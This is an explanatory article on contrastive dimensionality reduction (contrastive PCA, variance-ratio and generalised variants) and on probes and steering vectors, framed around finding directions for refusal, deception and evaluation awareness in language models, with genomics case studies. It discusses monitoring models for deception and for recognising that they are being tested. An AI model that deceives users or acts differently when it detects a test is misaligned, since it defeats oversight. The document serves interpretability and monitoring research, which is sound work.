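# Contrastive dimensionality reduction for finding refusal, deception and evaluation-awareness directions in language models

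## What does it mean to find a direction in a model's activations?

Contrastive dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods for comparing two datasets, only one of which contains the pattern a researcher wants to study. The methods find a few directions along which that dataset varies more than the other. Most were developed in genomics and neuroscience, where a scientist might compare treated cells with untreated ones.

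People who study large language models face a similar problem when they want to know whether a model is about to refuse a request, is deceiving its user, or has recognised that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Each of these may leave a trace in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, but so does everything else about the text. The usual tools for finding such a trace are simpler than contrastive dimensionality reduction, and any new method has to outperform them.

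### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

A layer does not compute the list afresh. In the standard design, for which Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, write out the equations, a layer takes the incoming activation and adds to it. One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps:

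next activation = activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer adds to the same sum, information that an early layer adds can persist to the end, and a researcher can read the stream at any layer.

Recording every activation is rarely practical. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) follows the common practice of keeping one vector per layer, taken at the prompt's final token, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to begin its reply. For each layer, a few hundred prompts then give a table with one row per prompt and a few thousand columns. All the methods below start from such a table.

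### Directions

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector v of length one. The projection of an activation h onto v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, written h·v, and it measures how far the point lies along v. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as having a position on thousands of sliders at once.

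Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Unlike in three dimensions, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.016 in size. So if researchers find directions with two different methods and their cosine is 0.3, the agreement is far beyond chance, even though the directions are about 73 degrees apart.

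Finding a direction is of little use unless concepts correspond to directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the text. If the concept vectors were all perpendicular, projecting h onto one of them would recover exactly how much of that concept h contains. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that they rarely are, so the projection also picks up a little of the concepts whose vectors overlap with that one.

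*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

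The survey's best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The model had represented the information linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Similarly, a failure to find a direction for "deception" may mean that the human label doesn't match the distinction the model makes. The survey does list evidence that refusal and truthfulness are represented linearly, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

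### Variation, and why the largest is often the wrong one

Suppose a researcher has n activations h₁, …, hₙ. Their mean μ is the centre of the cloud of points. The variance along a direction v is the average squared distance from the centre, measured along v only. The covariance matrix holds the variances along all directions at once:

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ, variance along v = vᵀΣv

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀΣv, then repeats the search among unit vectors perpendicular to those already found. These vectors are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

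Suppose a model is given a thousand prompts, half about cooking and half about programming, and refuses a few of them. The activations might form a cigar-shaped cloud, with cooking at one end, programming at the other, and the refused prompts slightly to one side. PCA correctly returns the long axis, but that axis tracks topic, not refusal. With other prompts, the long axis might track format or length.

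Measurements on real models support this picture, though not always. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small research model, a single principal component accounts for about 93% of all variance at some middle layers, compared with 4 or 5% in untrained copies. An axis that dominant is unlikely to represent a particular behaviour. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after two rounds of training on different data, a linear classifier could tell from the activations which round a piece of information came from, yet the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that even the direction most relevant to a model's next word can lie roughly 84 to 86 degrees from the main axes.

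By contrast, *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall, and found that the first principal component captured most of the difference between the groups. PCA works when the property of interest is the largest source of variation in the data.

### Difference of means and linear probes

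Labels remove the dependence on luck. Given activations from prompts that have a property (the positives) and prompts that lack it (the negatives), the simplest recipe is to subtract one average from the other:

d = mean of the positives − mean of the negatives

This is the difference of means. It points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, requires no training and has no settings to tune.

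A linear probe is a classifier that computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on positives and close to 0 on negatives. The weight vector w, scaled to length one, is also a direction.

The difference of means and a linear probe often give different directions, and an example with only two numbers per activation shows why. The first number is the property plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The group means differ only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). But a classifier does much better if it subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves only the property. The probe therefore points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away, and puts half its weight on a number that by itself carries no information about the property.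 In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a gap of this kind between their own probes and the differences in class means, so they built their interventions from the means.

### Reading and steering

Researchers put directions to two uses. In reading, they project a new activation onto the direction and take a high score as a sign that the property is present. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In steering, they change the activation while the model runs:

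h′ = h + αv

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software library for steering, write that a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. In one demonstration, they add a sentiment vector while the model responds to a request to comfort someone whose dog has died. The steered reply calls the loss of a pet "a very special and joyful occasion".

Success at detecting a concept may not carry over to steering the model towards it, or vice versa. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 144 labelled training examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent, and the score combines the three ratings. The comparison included sparse autoencoders and plain prompting. Sparse autoencoders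 are networks that break an activation into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Prompting means asking a model whether the concept is present, or telling it to express the concept.

| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
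| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe detect the concept about equally well, but the difference of means steers the model more than twice as well. The autoencoder feature detects the concept poorly but still steers better than the probe. Prompting steers the model much better than any direction in the table.

There is a straightforward reason why reading can succeed where steering fails. A probe needs only a signal that goes along with the property, and the later layers may make no use of that signal. Lee and colleagues call the two claims the formation of a representation and its use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them by experiment. They took a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, split its direction into autoencoder features, and ranked those features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the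 model's True or False answer responded to them. The rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features important only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones 1%. (The flips mostly went from True to False whatever the facts were, so the model became no more honest.)

A direction can predict a behaviour significantly better than chance and still have no effect on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed three directions linked to models giving way and changing their answers. Removing the directions with reading scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 cut the answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and even a good reading score may not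 show whether steering will work in a particular case. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it.

A failed attempt at steering is also weak evidence. Mehrafarin and Konstas took internal states from a model's written reasoning and pasted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was right. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks. Steering with one averaged direction per task left accuracy unchanged at 46%, but steering with a separate direction for each question raised it to 85%. Building the separate directions required knowing the right answers, so this isn't a practical way to improve a model,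 but it shows that a shared direction can fail even when many individual ones work.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is a good detector. A large enough push may move the activation to a place it never reaches on ordinary text, and a change in behaviour there is weak evidence of what the direction measures on ordinary text.

### Foreground, background and the word "contrastive"

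The methods so far either ignore labels or use them to separate two groups. Contrastive dimensionality reduction compares a foreground dataset with a background dataset and discounts the variation they share. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review by Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), discusses the standard demonstration, in which the foreground is images of handwritten zeros and ones laid over photographs of grass, and the background is photographs of grass alone. The texture of the grass varies so much that ordinary PCA on the foreground is likely to describe the grass. Discounting the variation also found in the background should leave variation that separates the zeros from the ones, even though nobody has labelled the digits.

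For a language model, the foreground might be activations on prompts that some models recognise as tests, and the background might be activations on ordinary requests with the same topics, length and layout. If the test prompts are also longer, the method cannot distinguish length from evaluation awareness.

The word "contrastive" has two other common meanings in machine learning, and neither involves a background in this sense. Contrastive learning trains a network by making two altered copies of each item, such as two crops of one photograph, and adjusting the network until the copies land close together and different items land far apart. Contrastive prompt pairs are pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) generates them from templates such as "Act as if you are extremely filled with love" and the same sentence with "hate". It then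 subtracts the activations pair by pair and takes either the average of the differences or their first principal component, a method related to the difference of means. Contrastive PCA subtracts one dataset's covariance from another's and doesn't need pairs.

The difference of means subtracts the background's average but ignores how the background varies around that average. Contrastive PCA in its usual form uses this variation but ignores the difference between the means, which Hawke and colleagues remove by first centring each dataset on its own mean. If refusal shifted every foreground activation by the same vector, the difference of means would find that vector and contrastive PCA would miss it. If refusal were instead stronger in some foreground prompts than in others, it would appear as extra variance, and the background would help to distinguish it from variance due to topic or format.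 Experiments are needed to determine which description fits refusal, deception and evaluation awareness, and whether using the background's variation as well as its mean isolates such properties better than a difference of means or a trained probe.

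## How do contrastive methods subtract background variation?

Contrastive PCA is the simplest method that uses the variation in both datasets. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* for any setting where researchers would normally use PCA and also have a second dataset containing the variation they want to ignore. Most later methods change only how they compare the two datasets, dividing by the second dataset's variation instead of subtracting it.

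### Contrastive PCA step by step

The method starts from a foreground table and a background table, which have the same columns but can have different numbers of rows.

1. Subtract the foreground's mean from every foreground row, and the background's own mean from every background row, which removes any shift common to the whole foreground.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of each centred table, C_X for the foreground and C_Y for the background.
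3. Choose a contrast strength γ, which can be zero or any positive number, and form the matrix C = C_X − γC_Y.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C and keep the ones with the largest eigenvalues, typically the first two.

The first eigenvector is the unit vector v with the highest value of

vᵀC_Xv − γvᵀC_Yv

which is the foreground variance along v minus γ times the background variance along v. Each later eigenvector has the highest value among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Unlike a variance, this value can be negative, which happens when γ times the background variance exceeds the foreground variance.

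An example with three independent axes shows what the subtraction does. Suppose half the foreground prompts and none of the background prompts trigger some behaviour in a model, while both sets vary in topic and format. Along the behaviour axis, the background contains only noise, with variance 1. The foreground has the same noise, but half its prompts are shifted by 4. This moves the foreground mean by 2, so each half is centred 2 away from the mean, which adds 2² = 4 to the noise variance, for a total of 5.

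| Axis | Foreground variance | Background variance | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 110 | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Format | 25 | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

With independent axes, the eigenvectors of C are the axes themselves, and each eigenvalue is a single subtraction. Ordinary PCA looks only at the foreground column and picks topic. Contrastive PCA at γ = 1 also picks topic, by 10 to 4, even though topic varies only 10% more in the foreground than in the background and behaviour varies five times as much. The two scores are equal when 110 − 100γ = 5 − γ, which gives γ = 105/99, or about 1.06. Above that value, behaviour comes first. (At γ = 1 it already comes second, so a researcher who kept two directions would have it, but would not know which of the two it was.)

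When γ = 0, the background has no effect and the method is ordinary PCA on the foreground. As γ approaches infinity, the method becomes equivalent to discarding every direction in which the background varies and running PCA on the foreground in the directions that remain. If the background varies even slightly in every direction, no directions remain, and the method returns the direction with the least background variance.

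A very large γ is risky for language models because it would confine the search to directions in which the background sample has no variance, and a small sample leaves many of these. After centring, 400 background activations can vary along at most 399 perpendicular directions. If each activation has 4,096 entries, the sample has no variance along at least 3,697 other perpendicular directions.

### Digits on grass

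For the digits-on-grass demonstration, Abid and colleagues made 5,000 composite images of 784 pixels each. They built the background dataset from grass photographs other than those beneath the digits. The zeros and ones were hard to tell apart when plotted on the first two ordinary principal components. With γ = 2, the first two contrastive components showed two clusters, one for each digit.

Ordinary PCA put most of its weight on pixels near the edges of the image, where there is only grass. Contrastive PCA gave positive weight to the pixels where a handwritten 1 usually falls, negative weight to those where a 0 falls, and little weight to the rest.

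Using photographs of the sky instead of grass as the background gave similar results. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports the same for photographs of bicycles. The background's covariance needs to resemble the unwanted part of the foreground's covariance. For a language model, this suggests that the background prompts need not match the foreground prompts one by one, as long as they vary in the same ways and by similar amounts.

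However, the digits are an easy test. Hawke and colleagues ran six contrastive methods on them, and all six separated the zeros from the ones reasonably well, so success on them gives little reason to prefer one method to another.

### Choosing the contrast strength

Contrastive PCA has no built-in way to choose γ, so Abid and colleagues run it with 40 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000. They measure how closely each pair of resulting subspaces aligns, group similar subspaces together, and take one representative from each group. The researcher then looks at a scatterplot for each representative and decides which is informative. In the 2017 experiments, the procedure returned three values of γ each time.

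In the same work, Abid and colleagues prove that the directions contrastive PCA ranks first, across all positive values of γ, are exactly the efficient ones. A direction is efficient if no other direction has at least as much foreground variance and no more background variance, with a strict improvement in at least one of the two. In the worked example, format is not efficient because a blend of topic and behaviour can match its foreground variance of 25 with a background variance of only about 20, so format does not rank first at any γ. The sweep will not miss an efficient direction if the values of γ are close enough together, but the theorem does not identify which efficient direction corresponds to the behaviour.

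Choosing γ by eye can lead to the wrong value. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) used happy and angry faces as the foreground and neutral faces of the same people as the background. The automatic procedure returned two candidates, γ = 0.2 and γ = 1.7. At 1.7, the faces separated by expression, the correct result. At 0.2, they separated by skin colour, which should vary equally in both datasets because the people were the same. The clusters were cleaner at 0.2, so a researcher without labels could easily have chosen that value.

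Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* that values of γ larger than 1 often do better in practice, and that no theory explained why. They also point out that if the foreground is the background plus an independent signal, then C_X − C_Y is exactly the covariance of the signal, which seems to favor γ = 1.

One explanation, from De Oliveira and colleagues, is that researchers have to estimate variances from limited samples, and the errors are largest where the variance is largest. For roughly bell-shaped data, the standard error of an estimated variance is about the variance times √(2/n), where n is the number of samples. With 200 prompts in each dataset, that is 10% of the variance. In the worked example, the topic variances would be uncertain by about 11 and 10, and their difference by about 15. An error of that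 size can easily hide the true difference of 4 on the behaviour axis. Raising γ from 1 to 2 subtracts another 100 from topic and only 1 from behaviour, which is more than enough to offset the error.

Their simulations show that the compensation can be sensitive to the choice of γ. They built two datasets with 100 dimensions and doubled the variance of two low-variance dimensions in one of them. Plain subtraction found those two dimensions with 100,000 samples but not with 1,000, where γ = 2 was needed. In a second simulation, γ = 2.6 gave the right answer while 2.2 and 3.0 did not, and nothing in the output indicated which value was correct.

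### Dividing by the background variance

The variance-ratio method avoids choosing γ by maximising

vᵀC_Xv / vᵀC_Yv

Chen, Wang and Giannakis (2018), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative Analytics of Multiple Datasets*, call this method discriminative PCA, and other researchers later published the same idea as cPCA++. The best direction v solves the generalised eigenvalue problem C_Xv = λC_Yv, and the largest λ is the highest ratio any direction achieves.

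Chen and colleagues also describe the method as ordinary PCA on whitened data, meaning data rescaled so that the background has variance 1 in every direction. PCA then finds the direction in which the whitened foreground varies most, and a final step converts that direction back to the original space.

In the worked example, the ratios are 1.1 for topic, 1 for format and 5 for behaviour, so the method picks behaviour. Division also handles sampling error more evenly. A 10% error in each variance produces an error of about 14% in the ratio, whether the variances are near 100 or near 1.

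Chen and colleagues show that the ratio method and contrastive PCA give the same first direction if γ equals the highest ratio in the data. In the example, that ratio is 5, and at γ = 5 the behaviour direction scores 0 while every other direction scores below 0. The ratio method thus amounts to contrastive PCA with the largest γ at which some direction still scores at least 0. Such a severe penalty on background variance favours directions in which the background hardly varies.

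### A nearly silent axis

Adding a fourth axis, along which the model's activations barely vary, shows the danger. Its variance is 0.06 in the foreground and 0.01 in the background. The difference of 0.05 is tiny compared with the behaviour axis's difference of 4, but the ratio is 6. The table also gives the score used by generalised contrastive PCA, which is the difference between the two variances divided by their sum.

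| Axis | Ratio | Difference over sum | Ratio, 0.1 added | Difference over sum, 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Format | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour | 5.00 | 0.67 | 4.55 | 0.64 |
| Nearly silent | 6.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.29 |

Both scores now rank the nearly silent axis first. Contrastive PCA still selects the behaviour axis for any γ between about 1.06 and 4.99, and selects the nearly silent axis only when γ is above that range.

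Adding 0.1 to every background variance solves the problem, as the last two columns show. This hardly changes a background variance of 100 or even 1, but it makes a variance of 0.01 eleven times as large. Golkar and colleagues include this fix in their version of the ratio method by mixing the background covariance with the identity matrix, which has the same effect as adding a little noise to the background, equally strong in every direction.

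Adding the constant means the method now needs tuning, but the constant is easier to set than γ. In the example, any constant between about 0.002 and 3.7 puts behaviour first. Below that range the silent axis comes first. Above it topic does, because a very large constant outweighs the background variation and turns the method back into ordinary PCA. Golkar and colleagues put both settings on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the working range in the example covers about four-fifths for the constant and about a third for γ. In their own test on handwritten digits superimposed on natural photographs, their method also separated the digits over a much wider range of settings than contrastive PCA did.

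The constant has to suit the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, every variance would be a hundred times larger, and a constant of 0.1 would have to become 10 to have the same effect. A value that works at one layer may therefore be wrong at another with larger or smaller activations.

Rescaling every column to variance 1, a common step before PCA, worsens the problem. Abid and colleagues (2017) warn that it gives noisy, low-variance measurements as much weight as the important ones. Rescaling each dataset separately would make all the variances in the worked example equal to 1, which would remove the contrast.

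### Generalised contrastive PCA

De Oliveira and colleagues designed generalised contrastive PCA to remove γ and to treat the two datasets equally. Hawke and colleagues write its objective as

tr(Vᵀ(C_X − C_Y)V) / tr(Vᵀ(C_X + C_Y)V)

The columns of V are the directions, and tr, the trace, adds up the variances along them. For a single direction, the score is the foreground variance minus the background variance, divided by their sum. A score of 1 means only the foreground varies along the direction, −1 means only the background does, and 0 means they vary equally. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of every score but leaves the directions unchanged. This is useful when neither dataset is a natural baseline, as when neuroscientists compare sleep with waking.

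For single directions, though, the new formula always gives the same ranking as the variance ratio. If r is the ratio, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the background variance gives (r − 1)/(r + 1), which rises whenever r rises. The behaviour axis, with r = 5, scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Another variant in the same software divides the difference by the background variance alone, which gives r − 1 and therefore the same ranking. The choice of formula still affects how easily a researcher can read the scores and how the calculation handles zeros.

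Directions with zero variance are common when there are few prompts. The plain ratio requires the inverse of C_Y, which may not exist when there are more measurements than samples, as Tu, Foss and Zhao (2021) note in *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset*. Dividing by C_X + C_Y fails only in directions where neither dataset varies, and de Oliveira and colleagues remove those directions first.

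This makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the answer reliable. With 400 foreground and 400 background activations of 4,096 entries each, the centred samples together normally span 798 dimensions, of which the background covers 399. Only the foreground sample varies in the other 399, so every direction there gets the maximum score of 1 and the method has no basis for choosing among them. This tie would occur even if both sets of prompts came from the same source.

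Adding a constant to the background variances breaks the tie in favour of the directions with the most foreground variance. Another option is to reduce both datasets to a few dozen dimensions with ordinary PCA first, but this can remove the signal. In the worked example, keeping two principal components would retain topic and format but lose behaviour. Collecting more prompts is safest. For contrastive PCA, Abid and colleagues show that the error in the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the smaller dataset. With 4,096 dimensions and 400 prompts, √(d/n) is 3.2, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

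### More than one direction

Researchers often want several directions, since a single direction may not fully capture a behaviour. Each method described so far finds a direction v that maximises vᵀAv / vᵀBv for some pair of matrices A and B. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) set out this shared form in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*.

| Method | A | B |
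|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | C_X | I |
| Contrastive PCA | C_X − γC_Y | I |
| Variance ratio | C_X | C_Y |
| Generalised contrastive PCA | C_X − C_Y | C_X + C_Y |

When B is the identity, the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise they are perpendicular only in the whitened space and can overlap in the original one. Woller and colleagues count this as a strength, because requiring perpendicular directions confines each later direction to the space left by the earlier ones. In *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, de Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) agree that overlapping directions suit the study of individual components but recommend perpendicular ones for reducing data to a few dimensions, and their software offers both.

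The trace formula and the template can also give different second directions. In the original three-axis example, the template ranks axes one at a time and puts topic second, with a score of 0.05 against 0 for format. The trace formula adds up variances before dividing. It gives 4/56, or 0.071, for behaviour with format and 14/216, or 0.065, for behaviour with topic, so format comes second. In general, the two calculations are equivalent only for a single direction, although Hawke and colleagues treat them as interchangeable. Anyone who reports a contrastive subspace with several dimensions needs to state which calculation produced it.

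### Several backgrounds, and a probabilistic version

A single background may not contain every kind of unwanted variation. Tu and colleagues developed unique component analysis, which accepts several backgrounds and sets the contrast strength for each automatically. It rescales all measurements to variance 1, then looks for the direction with the most foreground variance among those whose variance in every background is at most 1. With one background, this is contrastive PCA with γ set by the limit on background variance. Because of the rescaling, the method uses how measurements vary together and ignores differences in their individual variances.

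Tu and colleagues tested their method on photographs of actors showing seven emotions, to find what distinguishes fear from the other six. When they pooled the other six into one background, the emotions remained mixed together on a plot of the first two components. When they used six separate backgrounds, fearful faces were well separated from happy and disgusted ones. The equivalent for language models would be to use one background that varies in topic and another that varies in format. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, their method with one background separated the groups about as well as contrastive PCA, and the plain variance ratio separated them less well.

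Probabilistic contrastive PCA, from Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, replaces variances with likelihoods. It assumes that each data point comes from a few hidden factors plus random noise, and it chooses the factor weights W and the noise variance σ² to maximise

p(X | W, σ²) / p(Y | W, σ²)^γ

This favours a model that explains the foreground X well and the background Y badly. With γ = 0 it becomes a probabilistic form of ordinary PCA, and as the noise variance approaches zero it becomes contrastive PCA. The model can handle missing values and estimate its own uncertainty. In tests on the mouse data with added noise, it held up better than contrastive PCA. On the digits, Li and colleagues measured how tightly the two groups clustered with a silhouette score, for which 1 is the maximum and 0 means that the groups overlap. The score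 was 0.33, compared with 0.007 without a background. (Other models give the foreground hidden factors of its own, in some cases using neural networks.)

The probabilistic version also narrows the choice of γ, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. Their formula is valid only when γ is smaller than the ratio of foreground to background samples. In contrastive PCA, this corresponds to a contrast strength below 1. In the worked example, behaviour ranks first only when the contrast strength is above 1.06, so the probabilistic version could rank behaviour second but never above topic.

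### Whether a background counts as a label

Abid and colleagues describe contrastive PCA as unsupervised, meaning it learns without labelled examples. Woller and colleagues object that sorting data into two groups is a form of labelling, and they would call generalised contrastive PCA and its relatives supervised. De Oliveira and Sjulson accept Woller and colleagues' mathematics but not the term "supervised". In their view, a supervised method trains on examples of the output it should produce, whereas the labels here only define which datasets to compare. They place the method between supervised and unsupervised.

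The disagreement matters for any comparison with a difference of means or a probe. A contrastive method requires the researcher to know which prompts belong to the foreground, but not which foreground prompts triggered the behaviour, just as the zeros and ones were unlabelled. That could be an advantage when such labels are expensive or unreliable. The advantage disappears if the researcher tries many values of γ and keeps the one that best separates labelled examples, because the labels have then been used to choose γ. A fair test would train the difference of means and the probe on those same labelled examples, and evaluate every method on prompts that weren't used to choose its settings.

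## What did contrastive methods find in genomics, and where did they fail?

Biologists often suspect that a set of patients or cells contains subgroups but don't know how to divide it. A disease may have several molecular subtypes, or a drug may affect only some of the cells that receive it. Healthy or untreated samples are a natural choice of background in these cases. Early tests of contrastive methods mostly used data with known groups. Researchers hid the labels from the method, then checked whether it had separated the groups.

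### Mice, leukaemia and ancestry

The most widely used test case comes from a learning experiment on mice, with levels of 77 proteins in each sample. The foreground is 270 samples from mice that received shocks, some of which had a mouse form of Down syndrome. The background is 135 samples from mice that had neither the syndrome nor the shocks. (Hawke and colleagues count these as 270 and 135 mice. Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, call them samples, and repeated samples from one mouse would be weaker evidence than separate mice.)

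When Abid and colleagues plotted the foreground on its first two ordinary principal components, mice with and without the syndrome overlapped. They suggest that the main variation reflected natural differences such as age or sex. Contrastive PCA produced two groups, one of mice without the syndrome and one mostly of mice with it. None of the eight other methods they tried separated the mice as clearly.

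Hawke and colleagues conclude that shocks affect mice with and without Down syndrome differently, but the design cannot show this. The background mice had neither Down syndrome nor shocks, so a protein difference caused by the syndrome alone would also appear only in the foreground. To isolate the response to shocks, the background would need to include unshocked mice with the syndrome.

The leukaemia study used 7,898 bone marrow cells from one patient, taken before and after a stem-cell transplant, and 1,985 cells from a healthy person as background. For each cell, a sequencer counts the RNA molecules made from each gene, which indicates how active the gene is. Abid and colleagues kept the 500 genes whose variance was largest relative to their mean. The cells from before and after the transplant overlapped with ordinary PCA, and contrastive PCA separated them more clearly. When Abid and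 colleagues added cells from a second patient, contrastive PCA separated at least three of the four groups much better than PCA did. The two patients' cells looked more alike after the transplant than before, which Abid and colleagues offer as a hypothesis to test.

Some of this separation could be technical. If the laboratory processed the two samples on different days, that would also make the cells differ, and a background from one healthy person might not contain that difference.

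The ancestry study used genetic variants from people in five Mexican states. Ordinary PCA mostly shows each person's proportions of European and Native American ancestry, which hides the differences between states. Geneticists usually remove variants known to come from Europeans to avoid this. Abid and colleagues instead used a background dataset of Mexicans and Europeans, in which the unwanted variation dominates. People from the same state then fell closer together on the plot. The two groups farthest apart on it, Sonorans and Mayans from Yucatán, also live farthest apart. The background probably contained some of the variation of interest, since it included Mexicans, but the method still worked because the unwanted variation was much larger.

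Contrastive PCA gives no p-values, and Abid and colleagues warn that its patterns need separate validation. Here they had hidden labels and a map to check against. (Other researchers have since developed formal tests for whether a background is valid and how many directions are specific to the foreground.)

### A model with shared and specific parts

Contrastive PCA makes no assumption about how the data arose. Severson and colleagues start from an explicit model:

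foreground: x = Sz + Wt + μ_x + noise

background: y = Sz + μ_y + noise

Here z and t are short lists of numbers that differ from sample to sample. The columns of S are directions along which both datasets vary, and the columns of W are directions along which only the foreground varies. In the mouse data, z might capture age and sex, and t might capture Down syndrome. If the entries of z and t are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the covariances are

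C_X = SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I, C_Y = SSᵀ + σ²I

Their difference is WWᵀ, which is what contrastive PCA at γ = 1 looks for.

The two approaches can disagree when the data do not fit the model perfectly. Fitting the model means choosing S, W and σ² to make both datasets as probable as possible, and that probability depends on relative differences in variance. In the earlier worked example, the foreground and background variances were 110 and 100 for topic, and 5 and 1 for behaviour. Suppose each dataset has 200 prompts, and the model has two shared directions and one specific direction. Using the specific direction for behaviour raises the log-likelihood by about 59, compared with about 0.2 for topic. Fitting the model therefore selects behaviour, while contrastive PCA at γ = 1 selects topic.

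The model has no γ, but the researcher must choose the number of shared and specific directions. Severson and colleagues used two of each for the mice. For the leukaemia cells, they added a prior that shrinks unneeded shared directions to zero. This eliminated more than 100 of them, and the model still found the subgroups that ordinary PCA missed. Because each dataset has its own mean, μ_x or μ_y, a uniform shift in either dataset does not affect the directions the model finds, as in contrastive PCA.

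An explicit model also handles missing data better. About 1.6% of the mouse measurements were missing, and Severson and colleagues deleted more until 75% were missing. The model separated the two groups better than contrastive PCA, for which they had filled each gap with an average. Recorded activations have no gaps, so this advantage matters little for language models.

### Gene counts

Gene counts are whole numbers and never negative, so bell-shaped noise describes them poorly. Jones, Townes and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive latent variable modeling with application to case-control sequencing experiments*, replaced it with the Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. The expected counts in a foreground cell are

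a(Sz + Wt)

where a adjusts for how many molecules the sequencer captured from that cell, and no entry of S, W, z or t is negative. For background cells, the Wt term drops out, and each gene gets a scaling factor that absorbs overall differences between the datasets.

Jones and colleagues applied the Poisson model to 24 experiments. In each, CRISPR gene editing had disabled one transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes, and untreated cells served as the background. In the experiment that disabled HIF1A, the correlation between the activity of two other genes, LYZ2 and CCL4, was 0.12 in untreated cells and 0.74 in edited ones. A standard gene-by-gene comparison, which detects shifts in each gene's average activity, flagged only CCL4. The Poisson model gave both genes large weights in the same component.

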